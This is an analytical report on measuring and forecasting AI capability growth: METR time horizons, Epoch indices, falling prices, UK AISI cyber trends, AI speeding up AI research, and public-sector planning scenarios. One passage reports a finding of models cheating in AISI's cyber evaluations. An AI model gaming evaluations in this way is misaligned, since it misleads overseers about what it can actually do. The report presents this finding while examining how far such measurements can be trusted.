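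WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single line predicted its results best. Its models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not concentrated on in training. The WeirdML data also include only about a year of models from before the change, so the test could have missed a real acceleration. The three measures that did speed up consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. They also overlap in what they test, so they are weaker evidence than three unrelated measures would be. Epoch AI itself says the speed-up may not extend to tasks that are harder to check.

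A single exponential thus describes the three measures since 2023 poorly. Two exponentials with different doubling times fit better, as do several smoothly accelerating curves. Epoch AI could not determine the exact growth rate of any one measure.

### Why several curves fit almost equally well

The next table shows four curves for an invented index. All of them pass exactly through 100 at the start, 115 after a year and a half, and 140 after three years, when the data end.

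| Years | Two lines | Quadratic | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 115 | 115 | 115 | 115 |
| 2.25 | 128 | 126 | 126 | 126 |
| 3 | 140 | 140 | 140 | 140 |
| 3.5 | 148 | 151 | 152 | 153 |
| 5 | 173 | 189 | 201 | 220 |
| 7 | 207 | 256 | 322 | 940 |

During the three years of data, the curves are never more than two points apart, and the scores of real models could easily scatter by more than that. Even six months after the data ends, the forecasts differ by less than five points. Epoch AI's main test, predicting the next six months, therefore often can't distinguish one accelerating curve from another. Predictions over several years would distinguish them, but reasoning models have not existed long enough to check such predictions.

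The choice of curve hardly matters to an agency that will sign a contract in six months, but it matters more than anything in the data to one planning a system four years ahead. The first three years of data don't rule out the hyperbolic curve in the table, which reaches infinity after seven and a half years.

The choices of starting date and success rate add to the problem. METR's January estimates vary with the starting date. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about those estimates, wrote that the 80% horizon looked quite different from the 50% one, with a burst of progress that ended around OpenAI's o3, followed by a return to the earlier, slower slope. Someone who chose the starting date and success rate after seeing the data could support either an acceleration or a slowdown.

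### The price of a given score

Price is measured in dollars, which avoids the problem of units on one axis. The analyst fixes a test score and tracks the lowest cost of reaching it over time. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, did this for Epoch AI with five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. The price of a given score fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. The full study, Roodman (2026), *The plunging price of thought*, dates this trend from 2023, and coarser evidence suggests a similar pace since late 2021.

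In January 2025, one of OpenAI's o3 models could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for 0.04 cents a question. The price had fallen 725-fold, or about 80-fold a year. The average fall was much smaller, at 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics and 7- to 10-fold a year for game puzzles.

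The price of reaching any one score falls more slowly over time, so the decline is not exponential. Roodman and Bye find that the price falls 75-fold a year when a model first reaches a score, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that developers can charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up. The 13-fold figure averages over old and new levels of performance, so a budget that applies it to an old level will be too low. For example, a document-sorting service might cost $100,000 a year and need a level of performance that models reached two years ago. In a year, its annual cost would be about $7,700 at the average rate, but about $21,000 at the rate for older levels.

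Other methods give very different figures. *The Price of Progress*, a 2025 paper, cites estimates from about threefold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the level of performance. For *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. Statistical agencies usually follow the price of the same product over time, and by that method AI prices fell by only about 10% a year over 2025 and 2026. Adjusted for model quality, they fell by about half each year. The price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models used more tokens, which outweighed the lower price per token.

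These results can all be true because they describe different buyers. Roodman and Bye follow a buyer who switches to the cheapest model that meets a fixed standard. A buyer who stays with one model sees little change in price, and one who always moves to the newest reasoning model may pay as much per task as before. An agency whose contract ties it to one model therefore can't count on a 13-fold saving. A comment under Roodman and Bye's article points out that AI companies have sold some services at a loss, so part of the fall in price may be temporary.

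Zhu's paper also contains unusually clear evidence on the problem of units, showing that an index can rank models almost perfectly and still give the wrong rate of change. When Zhu removed benchmarks whose questions had probably leaked into training data, the ranking of the models hardly changed (the correlation with the old ranking was 0.998), but the annual change in the price index shifted by 0.49 log points, a factor of about 1.6 a year.

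### Trends from the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested frontier models since November 2023. Based on those tests, its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, found that models' success rate on apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks had risen from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50%. The success rate rose nearly fivefold and the odds of success almost ninefold, so this result alone doesn't give a single growth rate.

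In November 2025, AISI estimated that the 80% time horizon for cybersecurity tasks doubled every eight months. In February 2026, it shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published that May. Over 18 months, the earlier estimate implies 4.8-fold growth and the later one 14-fold. A department that based a plan on the November estimate would have had to revise the plan within one quarter.

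The later estimate does not depend on any single model, since leaving out any one of them gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated METR's doubling time for the same success rate and period and got 4.2 months. The two organisations use different tasks, so their agreement is some evidence that the result does not depend on the choice of tasks, though both test technical work with a definite result.

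Two models released after February, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, came out well above the trend. AISI could not say whether they belonged to a new, faster trend, partly because its tests, like METR's, had become too easy for them. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI also timed people on only a little over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest.

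To compare models over time, AISI gives each one at most 2.5 million tokens per task. Without this low limit, success rates are too high to calculate a horizon. The limit makes the comparison consistent, but AISI's *More compute, more capability* finds that raising it changes how fast the frontier seems to move. The Decoder reports that success rates across seven benchmarks rose by up to 25% with more computing time, and that newer models gained the most. A low limit can therefore hide part of the growth, while a chart that gives new models larger budgets than old ones combines the effects of better models and higher spending. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends comparing models at matched budgets over a wide range.

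In July 2026, AISI also compared open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with the best closed models in cybersecurity. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, performed about as well as a closed model from February 2026 on short tasks and one from November 2025 on simulated networks. AISI therefore estimated that open-weight models lag by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Officials can use this estimate without knowing how much the models differ in ability, because it requires only ranking them.

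By late October, AISI's blog listed no doubling time newer than the one from May. It also listed a finding of cheating in all of AISI's cyber capability evaluations, so the trend in raw passes could partly reflect cheating unless staff check how the models succeeded. On 1 December, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two models had just solved AISI's hardest simulated attack. This is strong evidence of a new capability, but a growth rate can't be calculated from a single change from unsolved to solved.

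### Saturated benchmarks and record-setting models

A saturated benchmark, on which the best models score near the maximum, can make progress seem to stop. Converting its scores into odds, the ratio of right to wrong answers, can instead exaggerate progress. On a test of 100 questions, a model with 98 correct answers has odds of 49 and one with 99 has odds of 99, so one lucky answer looks like a doubling of ability. Guessing also distorts scores at the bottom of the scale. For WeirdML, Epoch AI corrects for this by subtracting the score that guessing would earn, then dividing by the difference between the highest achievable score and the guessing score. On a four-option exam where guessing earns 25% and the maximum is 100%, this correction turns a raw score of 40% into 20%.

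Replacing a saturated benchmark with a harder one makes the differences between models measurable again, but the trend then depends on how the analyst combined the two sets of scores. A bend in the curve at the date of the switch may come from that choice. The simplest check is to plot each test separately and see whether both show the bend.

Many charts include only models that set a record on release, as Epoch AI and METR have usually done. The trend in these charts can never fall, and it favours models that scored well by chance. Suppose several equally good models take a test with a typical random error of three points. The best of two will score 1.7 points too high on average, and the best of eight will score 4.3 points too high. If developers go from two releases a quarter to eight, the record rises by 2.6 points even if the models are no better.

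Epoch AI therefore repeated its analysis with the main numbered releases of three large developers, whether or not they set records, and with two daily series, one of which prevents an increase in releases from looking like faster progress. Its main conclusions held in every case, so the acceleration on the three measures probably did not result from how Epoch AI chose the models. A chart of records still describes only the best model available anywhere, which a public body may not have permission to use.

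### A checklist for charts of exponential growth

- Find the unit. Minutes and dollars can double. For a percentage or an index, ask what grows by a constant factor, and don't accept a doubling time without an answer.
- Check whether the axis is logarithmic. If it is, a line that bends upwards means growth faster than exponential.
- Cover the last six months of data, extend the earlier trend and see how far it misses. Compare at least one other curve.
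- Move the starting date by a year and, for task length, change the success rate from 50% to 80%. Plan with the whole range of doubling times that results.
- Look for results close to the maximum and count the tasks that the best models still fail. If there are hardly any, treat the latest points as lower limits.
- Ask which models the chart leaves out, and whether old and new ones had the same budget, tools and number of attempts.
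- Check whether the tests changed at the date when the curve bends.

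## Judging how long the growth will last

A curve fitted to past results gives a growth rate but no reason to expect it to continue. Planners looking two or three years ahead also need to know what drives the growth and what could run short.

### Computing power and money

If the computing power used to train notable AI models keeps growing 5.3-fold a year, it will be about 150 times as large in three years. Suppose a hypothetical training run costs $1 billion and draws 100 megawatts today, and chips do 40% more computation per dollar and per watt each year. After three years, a run of the same duration would cost about $54 billion and draw 5,400 megawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. Unless chips improve far faster than this, spending and electricity use will have to grow several-fold a year to sustain the trend.

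Planners can usually see a shortage of chips or electricity coming, because factories, power stations and grid connections take years to build. Funding can fall much faster if investors stop believing that revenue will cover the cost.

Running models (inference) also takes computing power, and AI companies now use a lot of it for their own research. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, estimates from an OpenAI chart that daily token spending by a researcher at the company's 90th percentile doubled between 10 July and 15 August, to $7,500. Five more doublings would bring that to $240,000. Even if the true cost is a tenth of the list price, as dprkay assumes, this growth can't continue for long.

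### Better algorithms and data

Better methods and data let developers reach the same ability with less computing power. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the publicly known methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data reduced the computing power needed for a given result 12-fold, and better model designs reduced it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. Leading companies may improve faster, because they have unpublished methods and because some methods help only in large models. This kind of progress slows when good data run out or when researchers lack the computing power to test their ideas.

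Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, gives a more recent picture. If a model assigns the correct next token a probability p, its loss on that token is −ln p, and its overall loss is the average over many tokens. In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining losses of 13 of its models. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most other techniques only make use of the intelligence that pretraining creates, so progress in pretraining is the thing to track.

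Cotra, Denain and Cunningham of METR calculated on 24 November 2026 that OpenAI's pretraining loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). The ratio is large partly because the earlier fall was so slow. Mowshowitz notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later (*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026).

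The steep fall in loss may be a one-off. gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described the model finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming together. If the fall came from that backlog of research, the loss will fall more slowly once OpenAI has used it up. Mowshowitz also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is a measurement error, and OpenAI admits that it tested the models on only a small amount of text.

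Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (May 2025) described reports that pretraining was giving disappointing returns or had become hard to scale up. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, concludes from OpenAI's data that pretraining has not reached a plateau. A planner who had treated the reported slowdown as a lasting limit would have been wrong within a year.

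### Reinforcement learning, and why measures disagree

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts tasks and the developer rewards the attempts that succeed. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the gain coming from RL. The models came out 11 months apart, so the score rose by an average of two points a month. Epoch AI dates the faster growth of its index to April 2024, roughly when developers began to concentrate on RL.

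Loss and capability scores can therefore show different trends and both be accurate. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's falling loss curve on 4 December and also noted that loss leaves out everything a model learns through RL. Time horizons and capability indices include RL, but mostly on tasks with checkable answers. A planner who sees loss fall faster while benchmark scores keep rising at the same rate should conclude that pretraining has improved, and wait to see whether the improvement carries over to finished models.

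Some of the growth from RL can't be repeated. Suppose RL rises from 1% to 50% of a developer's training compute in two years, while the total grows 5.3-fold a year. RL compute then grows about 37-fold a year. After that, RL's share can at most double, so RL compute soon grows only as fast as the total. dprkay suspects that RL's share is already too high to double again.

A lack of tasks whose results can be checked could also slow RL. Newsroom America reports that RL is harder to apply when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

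### METR's assessment of Anthropic

AI now does some of the work of improving AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers each produced eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in their productivity. Kwa (2026), of METR, calculates from the same figure that coding agents more than double a researcher's output if the code is as good as before, though some colleagues at METR disagree.

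METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looks at the company's overall progress. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it between 12 August and 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The assessors held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that they did not try the unreleased models.

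Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times the earlier rate. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) omits the restriction to well-specified tasks, summarising the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

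METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thinks that factors other than AI mattered more in late 2025. One researcher it interviewed said hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help.

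Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which would be the most useful information for a planner judging how long the growth can last.

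Published figures also arrive late. Anthropic's public report in August put the speed-up below two, but METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version, according to Brinsa. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public learned of this on 5 November.

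### A faster trend or one large model

The main published evidence for the speed-up is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It has been rising by about 29 points a year, 1.9 times the earlier rate, so the earlier rate was about 15. But a one-time jump of 14 points on top of the earlier rate would produce the same total in the first year, and the index would then rise by only 15 points the next year.

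Claude Mythos, a new and larger model family, could have caused such a jump. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* notes that Mythos costs about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times larger. Anthropic could not keep increasing the size of its models at that rate. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a jump followed by growth at the old rate would fit the public models alone, but does not fit the unreleased models in METR's data. dprkay found that a jump plus a slope about 1.6 times the old one matches the data quite well.

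The table applies each estimate to a time horizon that had been doubling every 4.3 months, METR's January figure for models since 2023. When the index rises steadily, the time horizon grows exponentially, so if the index rises twice as fast, the time horizon doubles in half the time.

| Estimate | Speed relative to earlier rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 (1.3 to 3) | 2.2 months (1.4 to 3.3) |
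| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | 2.3 months (1.5 to 2.9) |
| AECI, other ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 | 1.5 to 3.9 months |
| dprkay, jump plus new slope | about 1.6 | 2.6 months |
| METR, models from all developers | 1.4 | 3.1 months |

Most public bodies can choose between several suppliers, so the bottom row is the best guide for them. METR offers two explanations for the gap between that row and Anthropic's own figure: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

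### Can the speed-up feed itself?

If AI speeds up AI research, better models could lead to still faster research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why researchers must already be working much more than twice as fast if capability growth has doubled. Capability depends on both training compute and algorithms. If algorithms supplied half of the earlier growth and compute growth does not speed up, algorithmic progress has to triple for the total to double. Research needs both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so tripling output takes nine times the labour. Cotra estimates that the required increase was four to nine times at the start and is about ten times now, because the easier ideas have already been found.

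Anthropic staff put their own speed-up at about 12 times in informal polls, which METR treats as very loose evidence.

The process could still stall, because faster researchers have to wait for experiments to run. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a doubled pace rules out the strongest version of this limit, in which extra labour hardly helps without extra compute. Davidson still thinks that a shortage of compute could slow research later, and that the evidence for continued acceleration "doesn't feel overwhelming at all".

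### The record of forecasts

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast that AI's time horizon would reach 24 hours by December. She started from a horizon of about five hours and assumed just under two doublings a year, which gave somewhat less than 20 hours, then raised the result in case the recent trend was faster. Her 20th and 80th percentiles were 15 and 40 hours. By March, after a single new model, she expected over 100 hours, which would require the horizon to double every three months for about 13 months. No published measurement has confirmed the new figure, but within two months she had abandoned a forecast meant to cover the whole year.

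Other forecasts overestimated the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, predicted that the best score on SWE-bench, a test of software repairs, would reach 85% by the end of that August. Commenters in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted that the actual best score was 75%. One of the scenario's curves also put the 80% time horizon at about four hours by the end of 2025, but GPT-5's was 25 minutes in August. Even if the horizon had doubled again by December, the curve would have been almost five times too high.

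AI progress has been both slower and faster than Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expected. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) reported having seen good arguments that models might reach eight-hour tasks by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached a little over two hours that month. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

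The AI Futures Project has since revised its views in the other direction. In August 2026, its most aggressive forecaster, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave a 50% chance that an AI able to replace a company's whole research staff would arrive before 2029. His model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, derive a speed-up of 1.7 times from METR's assessment. They now all expect an AI that can replace a whole research staff to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. In February, a simple model listed in METR's *Notes* had forecast that 99% of AI research would be automated in about 2032. Estimates of when AI will take over its own development thus differed by about five years within nine months.

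Naam compares such forecasts with work inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, task lengths extrapolated from capability scores are 33 times those OpenAI observes in its own work and 41 times those at Google. *AI 2027* forecasts task lengths more than 110 times those at either company.

Cotra's forecast and the *AI 2027* curve were each off by a factor of roughly four or five within a year, in opposite directions. A plan that depends on how large a capability will be in a year should therefore still make sense if it turns out to be a quarter as large as expected or four times as large.

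METR's figures also give a naive forecast of 200-hour tasks in July 2027, assuming that horizons double every 131 days from the 12 hours of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Starting from the ends of that model's 95% interval, 5.3 and 66 hours, gives December 2027 and September 2026. Starting from 12 hours with a doubling time of seven months gives June 2028. Like METR's other headline figures, the forecast is for a 50% success rate on well-defined technical tasks. Cotra points out that a project of several weeks often breaks down into shorter tasks, so very long horizons may no longer measure a distinct ability.

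### Planning with three scenarios

Planners can use three scenarios, since nobody can choose one growth rate from this evidence with confidence. In the slowest, time horizons double every seven months, the average from 2019 to 2025. In the middle one, they keep doubling every 4.3 months. In the fastest, they double every three months, close to METR's estimate for all developers together.

The slower scenario could occur even if computing power still doubled every year. If growth in computing power fell from 5.3-fold to twofold a year and algorithms kept improving at their present rate, the doubling time would rise from 4.3 months to between six and eight months, depending on whether algorithms account for half of all progress or a quarter.

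| Scenario | Doubling time | After 6 months | After 18 months | After 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower | 7 months | 1.8-fold | 5.9-fold | 35-fold |
| Same | 4.3 months | 2.6-fold | 18-fold | 330-fold |
| Faster | 3 months | 4-fold | 64-fold | 4,100-fold |

The faster and slower scenarios differ by a factor of two after about five months and by a factor of ten after about 17 months. Someone who can tolerate a twofold error can therefore plan about five months ahead using any of the three rates, but a three-year commitment should not depend on a particular level of capability.

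Suppose an office finds in December 2026 that the best agent reliably handles two-hour tasks from the office's own work, and that this ability follows the general trend. A project that needs agents to handle 16-hour tasks would have to wait for three more doublings, which would take until September 2028 in the slower scenario, January 2028 in the middle one and September 2027 in the faster one. US budget money for fiscal year 2029 arrives in October 2028 at the earliest, so the office can request it without deciding which scenario is right. If the project needs agents to handle 64-hour tasks, it would have to wait until November 2029 in the slower scenario. The office should then ask for a smaller first stage that works with today's agents, and make the rest conditional on a test.

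A review every six months is frequent enough for most plans, but a single review should rarely change which scenario a plan assumes. After six months, the slower and middle scenarios differ by a factor of only 1.5, far less than the uncertainty in a single leading model's horizon. After a year, they differ by a factor of about two, and results from several developers can begin to show which scenario fits better.

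These observations justify moving to the slower scenario:

- Leading models from several developers fall below the middle trend in two consecutive reviews.
- Developers postpone data centres, or growth in training compute drops to about twofold a year.
- OpenAI's pretraining loss returns to its slow decline of 2022 to 2025, and gains from RL shrink too.

These justify moving to the faster one:

- The speed-up across all developers rises from 1.4 times towards two.
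- The successors to Mythos continue along the steeper line, which a single jump would not explain.
- Outside evaluators find AI doing important parts of model training on its own, or designing evaluations that researchers consider useful.

Planners should not lengthen or shorten their estimate of how long the growth will last because of a record set by one model, the number of lines of code a company produces, or its employees' sense of working faster.

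## Checking whether the trend holds for public-sector work

The scenarios for future growth all start from technical tasks that an agent completes half the time. A benefits office does other kinds of work and can rarely accept a 50% failure rate. Before using the trend, the office has to adjust it for reliability and type of task, then test the result on its own cases.

### From half the time to nearly every time

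Solving METR's success curve, with its 50% horizon h and steepness b, for task length gives the length t at which it predicts a success rate p:

t = h · ((1 − p)/p)^(1/b)

The table applies this to an agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours, for two illustrative values of b.

| Success rate | Task length, b = 0.6 | Task length, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| 80% | 48 minutes | 2 hours |
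| 90% | 12 minutes | 53 minutes |
| 95% | 4 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 99% | 14 seconds | 5 minutes |

With b = 0.6, raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% makes the time horizon ten times shorter, a difference of about 3.3 doublings. If horizons double every 4.3 months and b stays the same, agents will go from completing 50% of eight-hour tasks to completing 80% of them in about 14 months.

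The 14-second figure is too uncertain to plan with. It depends heavily on b, and would be three seconds at b = 0.5 and 41 seconds at b = 0.7. It also describes tasks far shorter than those that determine the curve. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length. An agent that fails 1% of the time still has a 5% chance of passing 300 tasks in a row, so a smaller set could easily miss its failures. Also, if 2% of the tasks in a benchmark are broken, even a perfect agent scores 98%, and its 99% horizon comes out as zero.

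METR therefore doesn't publish a 99% horizon, though it expects the true one to follow a trend similar to those at 50% and 80%. The calculation is still a useful warning that an agent with a long horizon at 50% can have a very short one at 99%. According to METR, tasks where errors are serious and hard to spot are worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time. Even with a 99% success rate, an office that sends 10,000 payment decisions a month would make 100 mistakes.

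Checking can make up for some of an agent's unreliability. If the agent is right 80% of the time and reviewers catch nine out of ten mistakes, only 2% of the results go out with errors. Whether this saves any work depends on how long the checking takes.

### Other kinds of work

In July 2025, METR applied its method to other fields. Horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software. METR later reported that horizons for visual computer use, where the agent has to read a screen and click, were 40 to 100 times shorter than those in software, partly because models at the time perceived images poorly. At that ratio, an agent with an eight-hour software horizon would have managed screen tasks of only five to 12 minutes.

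These ratios are more than a year old, so an office shouldn't apply them to current models, but they show how much the type of task can matter. Many public bodies keep their records in old systems that staff can operate only through a screen. If horizons in both fields doubled every 4.3 months, a 40- to 100-fold gap would mean screen work trails software by about two years. An office could avoid some of that delay by giving the agent direct access to the data.

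Task length may also not predict whether a model succeeds. OpenAI tested models on SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance software jobs, and found no correlation between a job's price and the models' success rate. Price should roughly reflect the hours a job takes, and the METR researcher who reports this result can't explain it. Before an office plans with a time horizon, it should therefore check whether agents fail more often on its longer cases.

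### Messy tasks and judgement

In METR's original study, agents did worse on messier tasks, such as those with unclear goals. METR adds that agents' results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole.

METR (2025) measured this drop with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which attempted real issues from software projects. The model passed the projects' automatic tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 points. METR staff then read 15 of its solutions and found none good enough to use as is. That result is compatible with a true rate of usable solutions of up to 18%, and the model is now very old. But the same thing could happen in a benefits office, where a program can check that a decision letter has the right amount and the right paragraphs, but not that the claimant will understand it.

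Stronger models have made related mistakes. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. But it sometimes misread nuanced instructions, and on a more open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. Caseworkers have to make the same kinds of judgment when a file is incomplete or a rule has exceptions.

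In METR's November tests of judgement, staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. But Newsroom America reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models of a year ago. Both findings can be true if the bar is lower than the standard METR's researchers would use in their own work. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish, so an office whose main product is judgement should not expect to be given a doubling time.

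An office can still measure a model's judgement at a single point in time. METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 in September with five tasks, including one that used conceptual arguments people had already rated. An office could do the same with past decisions. Experienced staff and the model would each rate how well the decisions are reasoned, and the office would check whether the model agrees with the staff as closely as they agree with one another.

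### What OpenAI and Google see in their own work

The best recent data on real tasks come from inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) reports how often coding agents succeeded at research tasks that employees gave them. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, their success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October.

The average hides large differences between types of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). The odds of success were about 11 times higher for the checks than for the coding tasks. By comparison, the odds of success on two- to four-hour tasks rose less than threefold between March and October. The type of task mattered more than seven months of progress,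 even in an organisation that builds the agents and employs experts to use them.

Success rates are also harder to interpret when people help the agent. OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the earlier of two reports with that title, defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. A supplier can truthfully say that its agent does several days' work even if someone has to step in repeatedly, so a buyer should ask how often the agent finishes without help.

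*Gemini 4 Argon*, Google's safety report from October 2026, finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. Some parts of the work are becoming automated, but people remain involved.

### Naam's criticism and the replies to it

Naam's criticism of the best-known charts of AI progress is based on these internal data. For the same models, the extrapolated 80% horizon is 33 times the observed one at OpenAI and 41 times at Google. Naam also compares the observed horizons with the extrapolated horizon of the best model available on 1 September, which was 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's observed horizon and 177 times Google's, which implies observed 80% horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google.

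Naam blames the way researchers build benchmarks. They need tasks that a program can mark as passed or failed, so they end up with clear-cut tasks and leave out the messiness of real work. METR largely agrees, and adds that developers can train models on anything a program can grade, so any such test tends to overestimate performance in real work.

Naam's critics have raised three objections, one of which is that the ECI, the index behind the extrapolated horizons, may not be the ideal measure. This is fair, because nobody has measured a horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate. Part of the gap may come from converting index points into hours. If so, Naam's criticism applies more to the forecasters than to METR's measurements.

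Others reply that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, whose data Naam uses. That could explain part of the 133-fold and 177-fold gaps, since the best model in September may have been Anthropic's. It can't explain the 33-fold and 41-fold gaps, which compare like with like.

The objection about impossible tasks is more serious. Some tasks that employees give an agent may be impossible for anyone, for example because a file is missing. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of eight hours and b = 0.6 on possible tasks, but 15% of its tasks are impossible. To succeed at 80% of all tasks, it has to succeed at 94% of the possible ones, so its 80% horizon falls from 48 minutes to under five. Its 50% horizon falls only to about four and a half hours. A modest share of impossible tasks could therefore explain a tenfold gap at 80%, but not all of a 33-fold one.

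An office also receives impossible tasks, so the lower figure may be more realistic for it. Human staff can't complete those tasks either, so a fair comparison needs the human success rate on the same work.

Naam also argues, on weaker evidence, that OpenAI's real horizon has grown much more slowly than forecasters predicted. The rise from 23% to 46% on two- to four-hour tasks corresponds to a horizon that doubles every 2.8 months if b is 0.6, or every 4.6 months if b is 1, and neither rate is slow. The 80% horizon may have grown more slowly if agents improved mainly on long tasks. As researchers came to trust the agents, they may also have given them harder tasks of the same length.

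On this evidence, published horizons can greatly overstate what AI can do in real work, but their growth rate may still be about right. Newsroom America notes that people disagree about how to interpret the gap. An office can use the trend if it measures the current horizon on its own work.

### Trials in public offices

In the largest British trial, 20,000 government employees used Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into office software, between September and December 2024. The trial measured how much time staff thought they saved, which averaged 26 minutes a day, according to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025). This is about 6% of a working day of seven hours and 24 minutes. If they had used all of that time for extra work, they would have done the work of almost 1,200 additional employees.

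The figure rests on people's own estimates, which can be badly wrong. In a randomised trial by METR in 2025, experienced software developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster. The slowdown finding is out of date, since METR's *Progress Report* (2026) finds that more recent models do speed developers up. The developers' misjudgement of their own speed is still a reason to doubt surveys.

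*Understanding the evaluations role in measuring the impact of AI interventions* (Chivite-Matthews, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Department for Business and Trade tried to check its staff's estimates of Copilot's effect on their work. The department gave Copilot licences to a sample of staff from October to December 2024. Licence holders kept a diary for a week in November, recording what they used the tool for, how much time they saved or lost and how good the output was. Evaluators planned to interview a range of staff, watch colleagues do the same task with and without Copilot, and compare the benefits with the costs and risks.

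Observing people at work gave more mixed results than asking them about it. The department's evaluation, published in 2025, found that Copilot users summarised reports faster and better than colleagues without it, but analysed data in Excel more slowly and less accurately. It found no robust evidence that the time saved had made the department more productive, although it collected little data on this.

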